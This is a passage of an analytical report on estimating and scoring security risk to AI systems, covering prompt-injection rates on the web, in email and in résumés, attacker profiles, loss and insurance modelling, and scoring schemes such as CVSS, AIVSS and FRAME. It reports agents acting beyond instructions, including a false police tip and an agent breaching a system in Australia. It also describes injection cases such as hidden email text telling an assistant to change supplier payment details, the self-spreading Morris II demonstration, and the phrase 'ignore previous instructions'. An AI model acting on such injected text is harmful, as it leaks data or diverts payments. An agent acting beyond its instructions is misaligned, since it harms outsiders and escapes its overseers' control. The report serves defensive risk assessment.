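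CVE-2025-32711 is much closer to the company assistant's problem. Researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose information from a user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. A count of exploited AI flaws would include the Langflow entry but not the Copilot one, so it would reflect attacks on the software around models more than attacks on the models themselves. It is also unclear how reassuring the absence of known victims is, since victims of such an attack might not notice it.

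### Injections on web pages

The best denominator so far for an attack rate comes from a study of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) from an October 2025 crawl. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the 27,860 matches, partly by hand. Fewer than half were real prompt injections, and the rest included tutorials and news articles about the subject.

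Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. An agent that read 100,000 randomly chosen pages a year would encounter about one page containing an injection. The injections came from only 285 hosts, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages.

Most of the injections were no threat to a company's secrets. The researchers added more from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, though an injection could have more than one. About 8,900 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish. Some 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to find out whether a visitor was an AI. Only 13, on ten pages, tried to extract information. Even if all ten pages came from the main crawl, they would make up fewer than one in 100 million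 of its pages.

These rates are lower bounds, because the search could only find injections that used the listed phrases, and a careful attacker would avoid those. The rate could also be far above the web average on the pages a particular agent reads. For example, an attacker who wants to reach purchasing agents will put the injection on product pages.

However, some of the injections would never reach an assistant that receives only a page's text. More than half of those placed by website operators were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received plain text obeyed up to 8% of the time, but the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

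Google published a similar search in April 2026, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, nearly all of them crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller increase could easily be chance. The snapshots also leave out most social media.

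Security companies have found more worrying examples by searching for them. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a fraudulent advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. One such page held 24 injections, which an analyst could count as 24 attempts or as one.

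Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed reviewer. It grades injections by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see whether an injection succeeded. A crude command to delete a database therefore gets the top grade, "critical", even if no agent would carry it out. These examples prove that someone is trying such attacks, but searching for examples doesn't measure how often they are tried.

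### Injections in email and job applications

Email matters more than the web for the company assistant, but the evidence on it is weaker. Microsoft (2026) began monitoring email for a range of invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions from people but not from a model. Detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that they stayed high on weekdays for three months.

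In the messages Microsoft sampled, criminals had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that ordinary spam filters would not recognise them. The messages contained no instructions to an AI. This phishing pattern made up about 96% of the flagged volume, so counting every hit as a prompt injection would have overstated the number of injections at least 25-fold. The remaining 4% may not all be attacks either, because the Welsh flag emoji contains the same characters.

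Attackers send real prompt injections by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an October 2026 report from the security company Barracuda on emails that contain a conventional lure for an employee and hidden text for the employee's AI assistant. In one example, an invoice contained an instruction for the assistant to add an urgent task changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

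An engineer at Sublime Security, another email security company, told IT Brew (*Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*) that in one week he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of emails padded with hidden, harmless text to mislead AI filters. He had not seen the trick work. Without knowing how many emails Sublime scanned, a company can't tell whether a few dozen is a high rate or a negligible one, or scale the figure to its own mail.

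Attacks in job applications are better documented. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They built two detectors. One finds text that is too small or faint to see and uses a language model to judge whether it was hidden deliberately. The other compares what a person would see on the page with the text that software extracts from it.

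About 1% of the résumés contained hidden material. This share rose in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of such résumés has kept growing with the number of applications.

More than 90% of the hidden passages contained only data, such as lists of skills the applicant wanted the software to find, and no instructions to the model. Most definitions of prompt injection require an instruction, and under those the rate drops from one résumé in 100 to fewer than one in 1,000. If the true figure is close to one in 1,000, it is still over 100 times the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages. Job applicants have an obvious motive and know that software will probably read what they send. Neither rate would be a sensible guess for the company's email, because little of it comes from job applicants and none of it is collected from the web.

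### Asking the people who run the systems

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. This is evidence of how unprepared they were, but an organisation without tools to detect attacks can't report how many it suffered. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). A sample of that size is too small to measure rare events precisely. If 1% of organisations suffered a certain attack each year, a random sample of 139 would contain none of them about a quarter of the time.

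More recent surveys disagree widely. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, reported in 2024 that 77% of the companies it surveyed had identified a breach of their AI in the previous year. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 found that 13% of the organisations it studied had reported breaches of AI models or applications. All 600 organisations in IBM's sample had suffered a data breach of some kind, so 13% should if anything be too high for organisations in general. The sixfold difference between the surveys probably reflects what respondents were willing to call a breach more than how often attackers succeeded.

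TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that the analyst Craig Porter told a Gartner conference in 2026 that organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident. He also predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. If he is roughly right, a survey of "AI incidents" mostly counts events other than attacks.

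### Attacks that nobody notices

All these sources miss attacks that nobody detected. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents warned of this gap in ordinary monitoring, according to NIST Internal Report 8621.

The stolen contract shows how an attack can escape notice. Network monitoring shows the assistant connecting to its usual model provider. Malware scanners find nothing because the attack is an English sentence. The account records show the assistant opening a file it has permission to open and sending an email, which is part of its job. To recognise the attack, someone would have to compare the text the assistant read with what it did next. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants asked for records of what happens inside the AI system, which they called reasoning-layer telemetry.

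The company may not have those records. ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control them, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and duties to preserve evidence. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. For example, a complete log of the company assistant's work would include every confidential document it had read.

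An investigator who has the hostile email may still fail to reproduce the attack, because the assistant's output varies. If the email works 1% of the time and the investigator replays it 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every replay fails, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. The replays also have to use the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

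A company can account for missed attacks if it can roughly estimate d, the share of successful attacks it detects. If it detects one in four and finds two in a year, its best estimate of the total is eight. If it finds none, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of successful attacks is about 3/d, or 12 a year. The hard part is estimating d, and one way to do it is to have testers carry out harmless versions of the attack without warning the security staff, then count how many the staff notice.

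### Predicting exploitation from data

For ordinary software flaws, the public Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) already uses observed attacks to estimate the probability of future ones. It is run by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The estimates are updated daily and give the probability that attackers will try to exploit each flaw with a published CVE entry within the next 30 days.

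EPSS is a statistical model that uses facts about each flaw, including its type, age and supplier, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. It is trained on records from organisations whose sensors watch networks for exploitation attempts. From the facts that have tended to precede attempts, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each currently listed flaw within 30 days. Anyone can then check these estimates against what happens. Attackers should try to exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability within that period.

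The probability is the chance that a sensor anywhere will detect an attempt. It doesn't measure the chance that attackers will choose a particular company or succeed, or how much damage they will do. A flaw that the sensors can't recognise will also appear unexploited.

To be useful, an equivalent of EPSS for attacks on AI would need to forecast the rate of attacks on a kind of system, such as the number of hostile emails per million received by an assistant with access to files. Somebody will certainly try prompt injection somewhere in the next 30 days, so a system that copied EPSS would give it a probability of practically 100% every day.

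It would also need more examples to learn from. EPSS draws on a list of hundreds of thousands of CVE entries, while ATLAS has roughly 101 techniques. Breaking the techniques down by type of system, industry and month would provide more cases if organisations recorded attacks under consistent names.

The largest gap is in data on attempted attacks. Organisations would have to report the attempts they detected and how much material their systems had read, including for months when they found nothing. If only victims contributed, the forecast would be far too high. Someone would also have to read a sample of the detections, or a phishing campaign like the one Microsoft found would be counted as a wave of prompt injection. NIST has found little of this in place. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists scattered logs and limited ways to share information about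 incidents among the obstacles.

### Who attacks, and with what

When nobody has counted attempted attacks, an analyst can start by describing who might attempt them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, with observable criteria where possible. The evaluator states the profile before testing, and so can't redefine the attacker after seeing the results.

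Zhang wrote the taxonomy for developers deciding whether to release a model for anyone to download, and the attackers in question want to use the model for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical and similar weapons. Most of it carries over to attacks on AI systems. Access has to be added, since everyone has the same access to a downloadable model but not to a company's assistant. Two invented profiles for the company might look like this:

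| Attribute | Opportunist | Fraud group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Copies published injections | Adapts injections to the product |
| Knowledge of the field | None of the company | Knows its suppliers and how it pays them |
| Organisation | One person | Five people with separate roles |
| Infrastructure | A free email account | Look-alike domains and accounts to receive money |
| Money | Under $100 | $20,000 |
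| Time | An afternoon | Three months |
| Access | Can send email | Can send email from a supplier's hacked account |

The last row may matter most. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that researchers often assume attackers have information that real attackers seldom have. An analyst who adopts a researcher's threat model should check who could get the access it assumes. An attacker needs almost nothing to send the assistant an email, but might have to bribe an employee to change the model's training data.

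To estimate the number of attempts from an attacker profile, the analyst has to estimate how many such groups exist, how likely each is to choose this company, and how many attempts each would make. If 200 groups fit the second profile, each has a 1% chance of choosing the company in a given year, and each sends 50 emails, the company can expect an average of 100 hostile emails a year. Those emails would come in about two campaigns a year on average. If the groups choose independently, about one year in seven would have no campaigns, so a year without attacks is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

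Comparing an attacker's costs and gains helps with the second of these estimates. An attack is worth trying if its chance of success times the gain exceeds its cost. If the fraud group expects to make $200,000 from a successful campaign and thinks it has a 5% chance, the campaign is worth trying if it costs less than $10,000. Google expects attempts to increase because more capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers now use their own agents to cut costs. Defences that make a company more expensive to attack may lead the group to choose another target.

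### From a model's error to a loss

When a company's AI assistant follows a hostile instruction, whether anyone loses money depends on what the assistant has permission to do, whether the company can undo what it did, and how soon someone notices.

| What the assistant does | Permission needed | Can the company undo it? | Effect of slow detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a contract to an outsider | Search files, send mail | No | The other party to the contract gets no warning |
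| Puts false bank details in a summary | Read mail | Sometimes, if the bank can recall the payment | More payments go to the attacker |
| Deletes a folder | Change files | Yes, if a backup exists | New backups may replace the good one |
| Sends false instructions to customers | Send mail | Only in part, by sending a correction | More customers act on them |

Forcepoint also ties risk to permissions. It calls a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and a high-impact target if it can send emails or process payments. The false bank details are an exception, because the assistant only writes a summary and an employee with permission to pay then makes the payment.

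The employee might also prevent the loss. Suppose the assistant gives false bank details for a $50,000 invoice 100 times. Employees catch 60 of the errors, the bank recalls 15 payments, and 25 payments are lost. The loss is $50,000 per completed fraud but averages $12,500 per error by the assistant. An analyst who takes the success rate from a test that counts the assistant's errors has to use the $12,500 figure.

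Time to detection can affect the size of the loss more than anything else. If the company pays that supplier $50,000 every week and the false details stay in its records, a fraud discovered within a week costs $50,000 and one discovered after ten weeks costs $500,000. A ten-week delay is plausible, since TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In that case an agent acted without instructions and there was no attack, but a company would have much the same difficulty noticing either. Stopping the assistant may also take longer than disconnecting a computer, because, as ExecutiveGov notes, isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several tools and services.

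Some of the harm falls on people outside the company. The stolen contract may contain a supplier's prices, and the supplier could lose business without learning why. A TechRadar writer estimates that about half of the incidents he counted at AI laboratories reached an outside party. Outsiders can't limit the damage until they hear about it, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents had breached a system there. Unless the supplier sues or leaves, its loss won't appear in the company's accounts, so whoever estimates the cost has to state whose losses are included. A company may reasonably budget for only its own losses, but a regulator or government agency should count everyone's.

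Dollar amounts usually come from breach-cost surveys, but readers often take the wrong figure from them. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, separates incidents in which AI is the victim from those in which attackers use it to deceive people. IBM's 2025 report found that 13% of organisations had breaches of AI models or applications, which belong to the first group. It also found that attackers used AI in 16% of breaches, mostly for phishing and deepfakes, which belong to the second. The report's headline average cost of $4.44 million covers data breaches of every kind.

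The $4.44 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from one hostile email to the assistant, because it isn't specific to attacks on AI and it averages breaches that were serious enough to get into the survey. For now, the company will usually get a better estimate by pricing its own contracts, payments and repair work. IBM also found that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, but this would be weak evidence for buying such controls if organisations without an AI breach lacked them just as often.

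### Losses that arrive together

An accurate estimate of one company's risk can mislead an insurer that covers 1,000 such companies, because it doesn't show whether their losses are independent. Suppose each company has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an attack on its AI assistant. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a given year is below 0.2%.

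Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that someone finds an attack that works on all of them. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Reserves of $50 million, which would be ample in the first case, would cover only 5% of that loss.

There is reason to expect successful attacks on different companies to be substantially correlated. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, so attackers already reuse one another's text. Using several models doesn't remove the correlation, because attacks developed against one model often work on others. The correlation isn't perfect, though, since companies give the same model different permissions and attackers can't exploit every victim at once.

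Attacks may also spread from one company to the next. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a demonstration in which a hostile email entered an AI assistant's database and caused the assistant to write emails containing sensitive information and the same hostile instructions. If a recipient used a similar assistant, it could then spread the attack in the same way.

Software suppliers can create the same kind of exposure. In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, included a prompt with instructions for the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. The update put every customer who installed it at risk, but Amazon could also correct the fault for all of them at once, and it issued a corrected version two days later. A shared fault can cause extensive damage even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about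 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Insurers have begun to change how their policies treat AI. Many older policies don't mention it, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue after a loss about whether it is covered. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover harms such as injury, property damage and defamation. An insurer that adopts them could refuse a claim over a defamatory message that a company's AI assistant sent to a customer.

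The company would more likely claim for the stolen contract under a cyber policy. Such policies often require a security failure or unauthorised access, and a lawyer could argue that there was neither, since nobody broke in and the assistant had permission to open the file. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added policy wording that counts a failure of computer security caused by AI as a security failure. That helps, but the company would still have to show that there was a failure of security when the assistant followed a stranger's instructions, and not just an error. It would do better to ask the insurer about this exact case before buying the policy.

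Policy wording also affects how much anyone will later know about losses. Insurers learn what attacks cost from the claims they pay, as they did with fires and car accidents. If they exclude attacks on AI, they won't collect that information, and the next insurer to consider covering these attacks will have just as little data.

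## Scores that rank the threats to one system

Few companies know how often attackers will target their AI systems or what a successful attack will cost. Even without those estimates, a company with a dozen known weaknesses and time to fix three can use a scoring system to choose among them. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about each weakness or attack, a formula turns the answers into a score, and the company starts with the highest score.

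### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself. Risk also depends on where the flaw is and how likely someone is to exploit it. Suppose two companies use the same email assistant, which sometimes follows instructions in emails from strangers. One company lets it search every contract, and the other only public price lists. The flaw is equally severe at both, but an attack could do far more harm to the first company.

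The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. *SkillVetBench* (2026) describes version 4.0, in which the assessor records how hard the vulnerability is to exploit, how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system and of other systems, and how mature the known exploits are. A published function calculates the score from these answers, so assessors who give the same answers get the same score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and anything above that as critical.

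A company can adjust a CVSS score for its own environment, but even the adjusted score doesn't estimate how many attacks will occur or how much money they will cost. Organisations often use it as if it did. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring the risks of AI systems in operation, repeats others' criticism of CVSS as a proxy for organisational risk.

### Four general schemes applied to language models

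Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether general schemes can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They scored each attack with four schemes:

- CVSS, in an earlier version than 4.0.
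- DREAD, which averages ratings out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating, which multiplies a likelihood by an impact, each an average of several ratings.
- SSVC, a decision tree that gives no number and instead tells a supplier how urgently to act.

Three language models did the scoring, and the researchers averaged their answers and checked the reasoning. To test this method, they had the models score nine ordinary software flaws that already had official ratings. The models' CVSS answers matched the official ones completely for seven of the nine flaws, but their SSVC answers did so for only one. The official ratings are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

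Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that most of the ratings hardly varied. DREAD's damage rating was usually 7, 8 or 9, and within five of the seven attack types its standard deviation was less than 10% of its mean. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same attack vector, "network". In SSVC, all eight model extraction attacks had the most urgent rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing schemes are a poor fit for attacks on language models and that the field needs new schemes.

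The results support a weaker conclusion, that a rating can't help rank attacks if it is the same for all of them. Such a rating may still be correct. Model extraction attacks all threaten confidentiality, for example, so a scheme that gave them different kinds of impact would be wrong. Averaging three models' answers also reduces variation. The final CVSS scores did vary, from 5.3 to 9.3 among the poisoning attacks alone.

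The disagreements between schemes are more troubling. For PAIR, an automated jailbreak, the CVSS answers gave a low impact on confidentiality and a high one on integrity. The OWASP ratings for the same attack were 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. A company that used both schemes would not know whether to protect confidentiality or integrity. The schemes may disagree because nobody specified a system. A jailbreak threatens confidentiality much more in a chatbot that holds patient records than in one that writes public announcements.

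Some of the printed scores are also wrong. Four white-box jailbreaks have identical CVSS answers, so the formula gives 7.5 for all of them, but one is printed as 7.1. Two other jailbreaks are printed as 7.2 (high), but the formula gives 5.8 (medium) for their answers.

### OWASP's score for agents

CVSS can also miss dangers that are specific to agents. *SkillVetBench* scores add-ons for agents with both CVSS and its own agentic score. In one example, weaknesses involving data exposure and the supply chain had CVSS scores of only 1.84 and 2.30, but the tool judged them suspicious, partly because the add-on's instructions could lead an agent to leak data. A language model made these judgements, so the example shows that the two scores can disagree but not which one is right.

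OWASP is developing a score that combines both kinds of information, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score, B, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − B) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor sets to 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M reflects the controls in place and ranges from 0.67 to 1.

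Suppose the company assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5, its factors add up to 4.5, and a demonstration exists. Ignoring controls, the uplift is 3.5 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.5, and the final score is 8.0. If an employee must approve every outgoing message, the autonomy factor falls from 1 to 0 and the score falls to 7.7. Both scores are in the high band, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal. The approval rule might therefore prevent most contract thefts without changing the flaw's priority.

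The assessor could also account for the approval rule by lowering M. But M can't go below 0.67, so even a perfect control would remove only a third of the score. Lowering both M and the autonomy factor would count the rule twice.

OWASP says its scores are ordinal and warns against averaging them across findings. It considers 9.4 and 9.7 equivalent but 6.8 and 7.2 meaningfully different, because a boundary separates the second pair. This rule is workable for sorting a queue of findings, but it also makes 7.0 equivalent to 8.9 and different from 6.9.

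The formula has changed a great deal between versions. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the agentic factors. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used that version and gave a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 an overall score of 6.3, which implies that the factors added up to about 4. Version 0.8 gives 9.3 for the same inputs. This moves the threat from medium to critical without any change in the protocol, so a company should record the version along with the score.

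AIVSS can rank flaws in different agents differently from CVSS, because a modest flaw in a powerful agent may score higher than a worse flaw in a limited one. It may add little when ranking flaws within one agent, because the ten factors mostly describe the agent and an assessor may well give them the same values for every flaw. If T and M are also the same for every flaw, a higher CVSS score always gives a higher AIVSS score, so the two rankings are identical.

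### Risk matrices

To get from severity to risk, many organisations rate likelihood and impact separately, then look up the combination in a table called a risk matrix. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) provides five-level scales, from very low to very high. Assessors rate how likely an attacker is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm, then combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood.

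NIST also attaches numbers to the levels. On a scale from 0 to 100, low covers 5 to 20, moderate covers 21 to 79 and high covers 80 to 95. These numbers are ordinal, and the moderate level takes up most of the scale.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapt NIST's approach to AI agents and use a smaller matrix:

| | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
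| High likelihood | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate likelihood | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low likelihood | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Suppose the company defines a low likelihood as under 10% a year and a high one as over 50%. It defines a moderate impact as $100,000 to $1 million and a high impact as anything above that. Fraudulent payment instructions have a 60% chance of costing it $200,000, so their likelihood is high, their impact is moderate and their score is 6. Theft of its most valuable files has an 8% chance of costing $10 million, which gives a low likelihood, a high impact and a score of 3. The expected loss is $120,000 from the payments and $800,000 from the files, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher.

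Changing the scores in the cells wouldn't solve the problem, because each cell covers such a wide range of risks that some pairs will be in the wrong order whatever the scores are. If the cell for low likelihood and high impact ranked above the cell for high likelihood and moderate impact, a 0.1% chance of losing $1.1 million would outrank a 90% chance of losing $900,000. The first has an expected loss of $1,100 and the second $810,000.

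The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also found that when more likely events tend to do less harm, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

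Attacks on AI systems may often have this negative correlation, because crude attacks are common and skilled, damaging ones are rare. A matrix still works when one threat is both likelier and more harmful than another, because it will never score that threat lower, but the company hardly needs a matrix for such obvious cases.

### Four frameworks built for machine learning

Researchers have also built frameworks specifically for machine learning, but these measure different things. Breier and colleagues score how well a company protects its assets. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) measures the damage an attack does to a model and the effort the attack requires. Van hamme and colleagues trace the routes by which an attacker could cause a specific harm. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks a long list of attacks against one system.

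| Framework | Inputs | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | Value of each asset; relevance and quality of each control | Weighted average | Protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability, from 0 to 1 |
| Schröder and Breier | Model performance after an attack; attacker's steps, time and hardware | Adds up the losses in performance, keeps the measures of effort separate | One damage figure and three measures of effort |
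| Van hamme and colleagues | Ratings of attackers' skill, remaining chance of success, and impact | Attack tree, then the matrix above | Risk from 1 to 9 for each harmful scenario |
| Shapira and colleagues | Owner's questionnaire; success rates from published papers | Feasibility × success rate × impact | Score from 0 to 10 for each attack |

In the method of Breier and colleagues, the assessor values each asset from 1 to 100 and rates how much each control contributes to protecting it. A control's weight w is its share of the total contribution, so the weights for each asset add up to 1. The assessor then gives each control an implementation score s from 0 to 1, and the asset's protection score is

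P = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

This score doesn't estimate the chance or cost of an attack. It also depends heavily on which controls are listed. Suppose only two controls protect the company's contracts, with equal weights. Employee approval is fully in place (1.0) and a mail filter is half finished (0.5), so the protection score is 0.75. If the assessor removes the filter as not applicable, the score rises to 1.0, although the contracts are no safer. Breier and colleagues require assessors to document a valid reason for every removal.

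The method also uses an assumed formula for the cost of each control to find the lowest cost per unit of protection. In the example, implementing three controls fully would cost 57,000 units. The most cost-efficient plan implements them to 80%, 70% and 70%, which costs about 31,500 by the same formula. The method doesn't estimate the losses these controls would prevent, so the company can't tell from this whether the protection is worth 31,500.

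Schröder and Breier follow ISO/IEC 27004, an international standard on measuring information security. In their case study, they poisoned half the training images of a model that recognises German traffic signs, which cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 6%. They measured the damage by subtracting accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score each from 1 and adding the results. The F1 score already combines precision and recall, so the sum largely counts the same errors several times.

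They report damage of 4.62, but their own table gives

0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89,

and four metrics between 0 and 1 could never add up to more than 4. The attacker's effort came to 21 steps, about 1,037 seconds, and the use of 9% of a processor and 8 GB of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier decided not to combine these into one number because they had no common unit, which seems wise.

They nevertheless class the attack as a critical risk, because it does great damage for little effort. The measured effort leaves out getting access to half the training images, which may be the hardest part. A stranger might find that impossible, while an employee in charge of the images might find it easy, so the risk differs between them even though the damage figure is the same.

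Van hamme and colleagues pay much more attention to access. They start from a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and list the objectives an attacker would have to achieve to cause it. They then list the possible routes to each objective and rate each route by whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether the existing controls would stop it. Each objective gets the likelihood of its easiest route, and the whole scenario gets the likelihood of its hardest objective.

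Their main example closely resembles the company assistant. A small software business uses the agent OpenClaw to answer support emails, and a malicious customer sends it hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. The attacker has to manipulate the model and then get the data out. Both steps are highly likely and the impact is high, so the scenario scores 9.

Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access doesn't lower the score, because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still send the data. Restricting the addresses the agent can write to and removing suspicious links from its replies lowers the score to 3, although the model is still just as easy to manipulate. Even someone who distrusts the numbers can use the tree to see that the sandbox leaves other routes open.

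The rules for combining likelihoods can underestimate or overestimate risk. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but counting only the easiest route gives 20%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. It can also overestimate risk when an attacker must achieve more than one objective. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance, the attacker achieves both 25% of the time, but using the likelihood of the harder one gives 50%.

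### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME comes closest to combining the quantities a risk estimate needs. Shapira and colleagues designed it for people who know their system well but aren't experts in adversarial attacks. The system's owner chooses one kind of attacker and fills in a questionnaire about the system, the attacker's opportunities and the harm various failures would cause. Software then scores every attack on a prepared list.

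FRAME first calculates how feasible each attack is. An attack requires certain conditions, such as being able to alter the training data or see the model's answers, and FRAME uses the owner's replies to score each condition from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the scores of the conditions the attack requires, so two conditions that score 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.4. FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's product and rescales the logarithms so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

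The success rate comes from published papers. Shapira and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract attacks and their success rates from papers published since 2010. FRAME looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If none match exactly, it averages the results of looser matches, giving closer ones more weight. The likelihood of the attack is then

L = normalised feasibility × success rate.

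Some attacks can be either digital, such as altering an image file, or physical, such as putting a sticker on a sign. FRAME calculates L for both modes and combines them:

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).

The last component, I, summarises the impact. The final score is

S = L × I × 10,

with a maximum of 10. Some attacks get a score of 0 regardless of the formula. For instance, an attack that needs the model's confidence scores is impossible if the attacker sees only its decisions.

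The main example is an online shop that uses a model to score customers' reviews and displays the best ones first. The attacker can submit reviews by posing as a buyer. FRAME's five highest scores were:

| Attack | Aim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Submit variations of a review and keep those that rise in the list | Integrity | 5.984 |
| Train a substitute model on public reviews and use it to write reviews that score well | Integrity | 5.593 |
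| Find reviews that take a long time to process by timing their appearance | Availability | 2.849 |
| Use a substitute model to find reviews that take a long time to process | Availability | 2.737 |
| Copy the scoring model by observing where reviews appear | Privacy | 2.682 |

One of the paper's figures attaches some of these scores to the wrong attacks, but the text and a later example both give the order above. That order is plausible, because someone who wants to promote a product gains more from a favourable review at the top of the page than from slowing down the site.

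Shapira and colleagues also applied FRAME to five other systems: a malware detector for email, traffic control in a mobile network, image quality ranking, satellite beam control and product relevance classification. Developers and researchers who worked with each system said whether they agreed with its five top threats. Three experts in adversarial attacks then discussed each case and filled in a questionnaire together. The experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems. Their ratings for individual attacks averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

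### Does FRAME work?

The published formula for impact is the wrong way round. It is

I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …,

where each s is the severity of one harm the attack would cause, from 0 to 1. Shapira and colleagues say that I rises with the number of harms and their severity, but this formula makes it fall. An attack with a single harm of severity 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1, while one of severity 0.1 gets 0.9.

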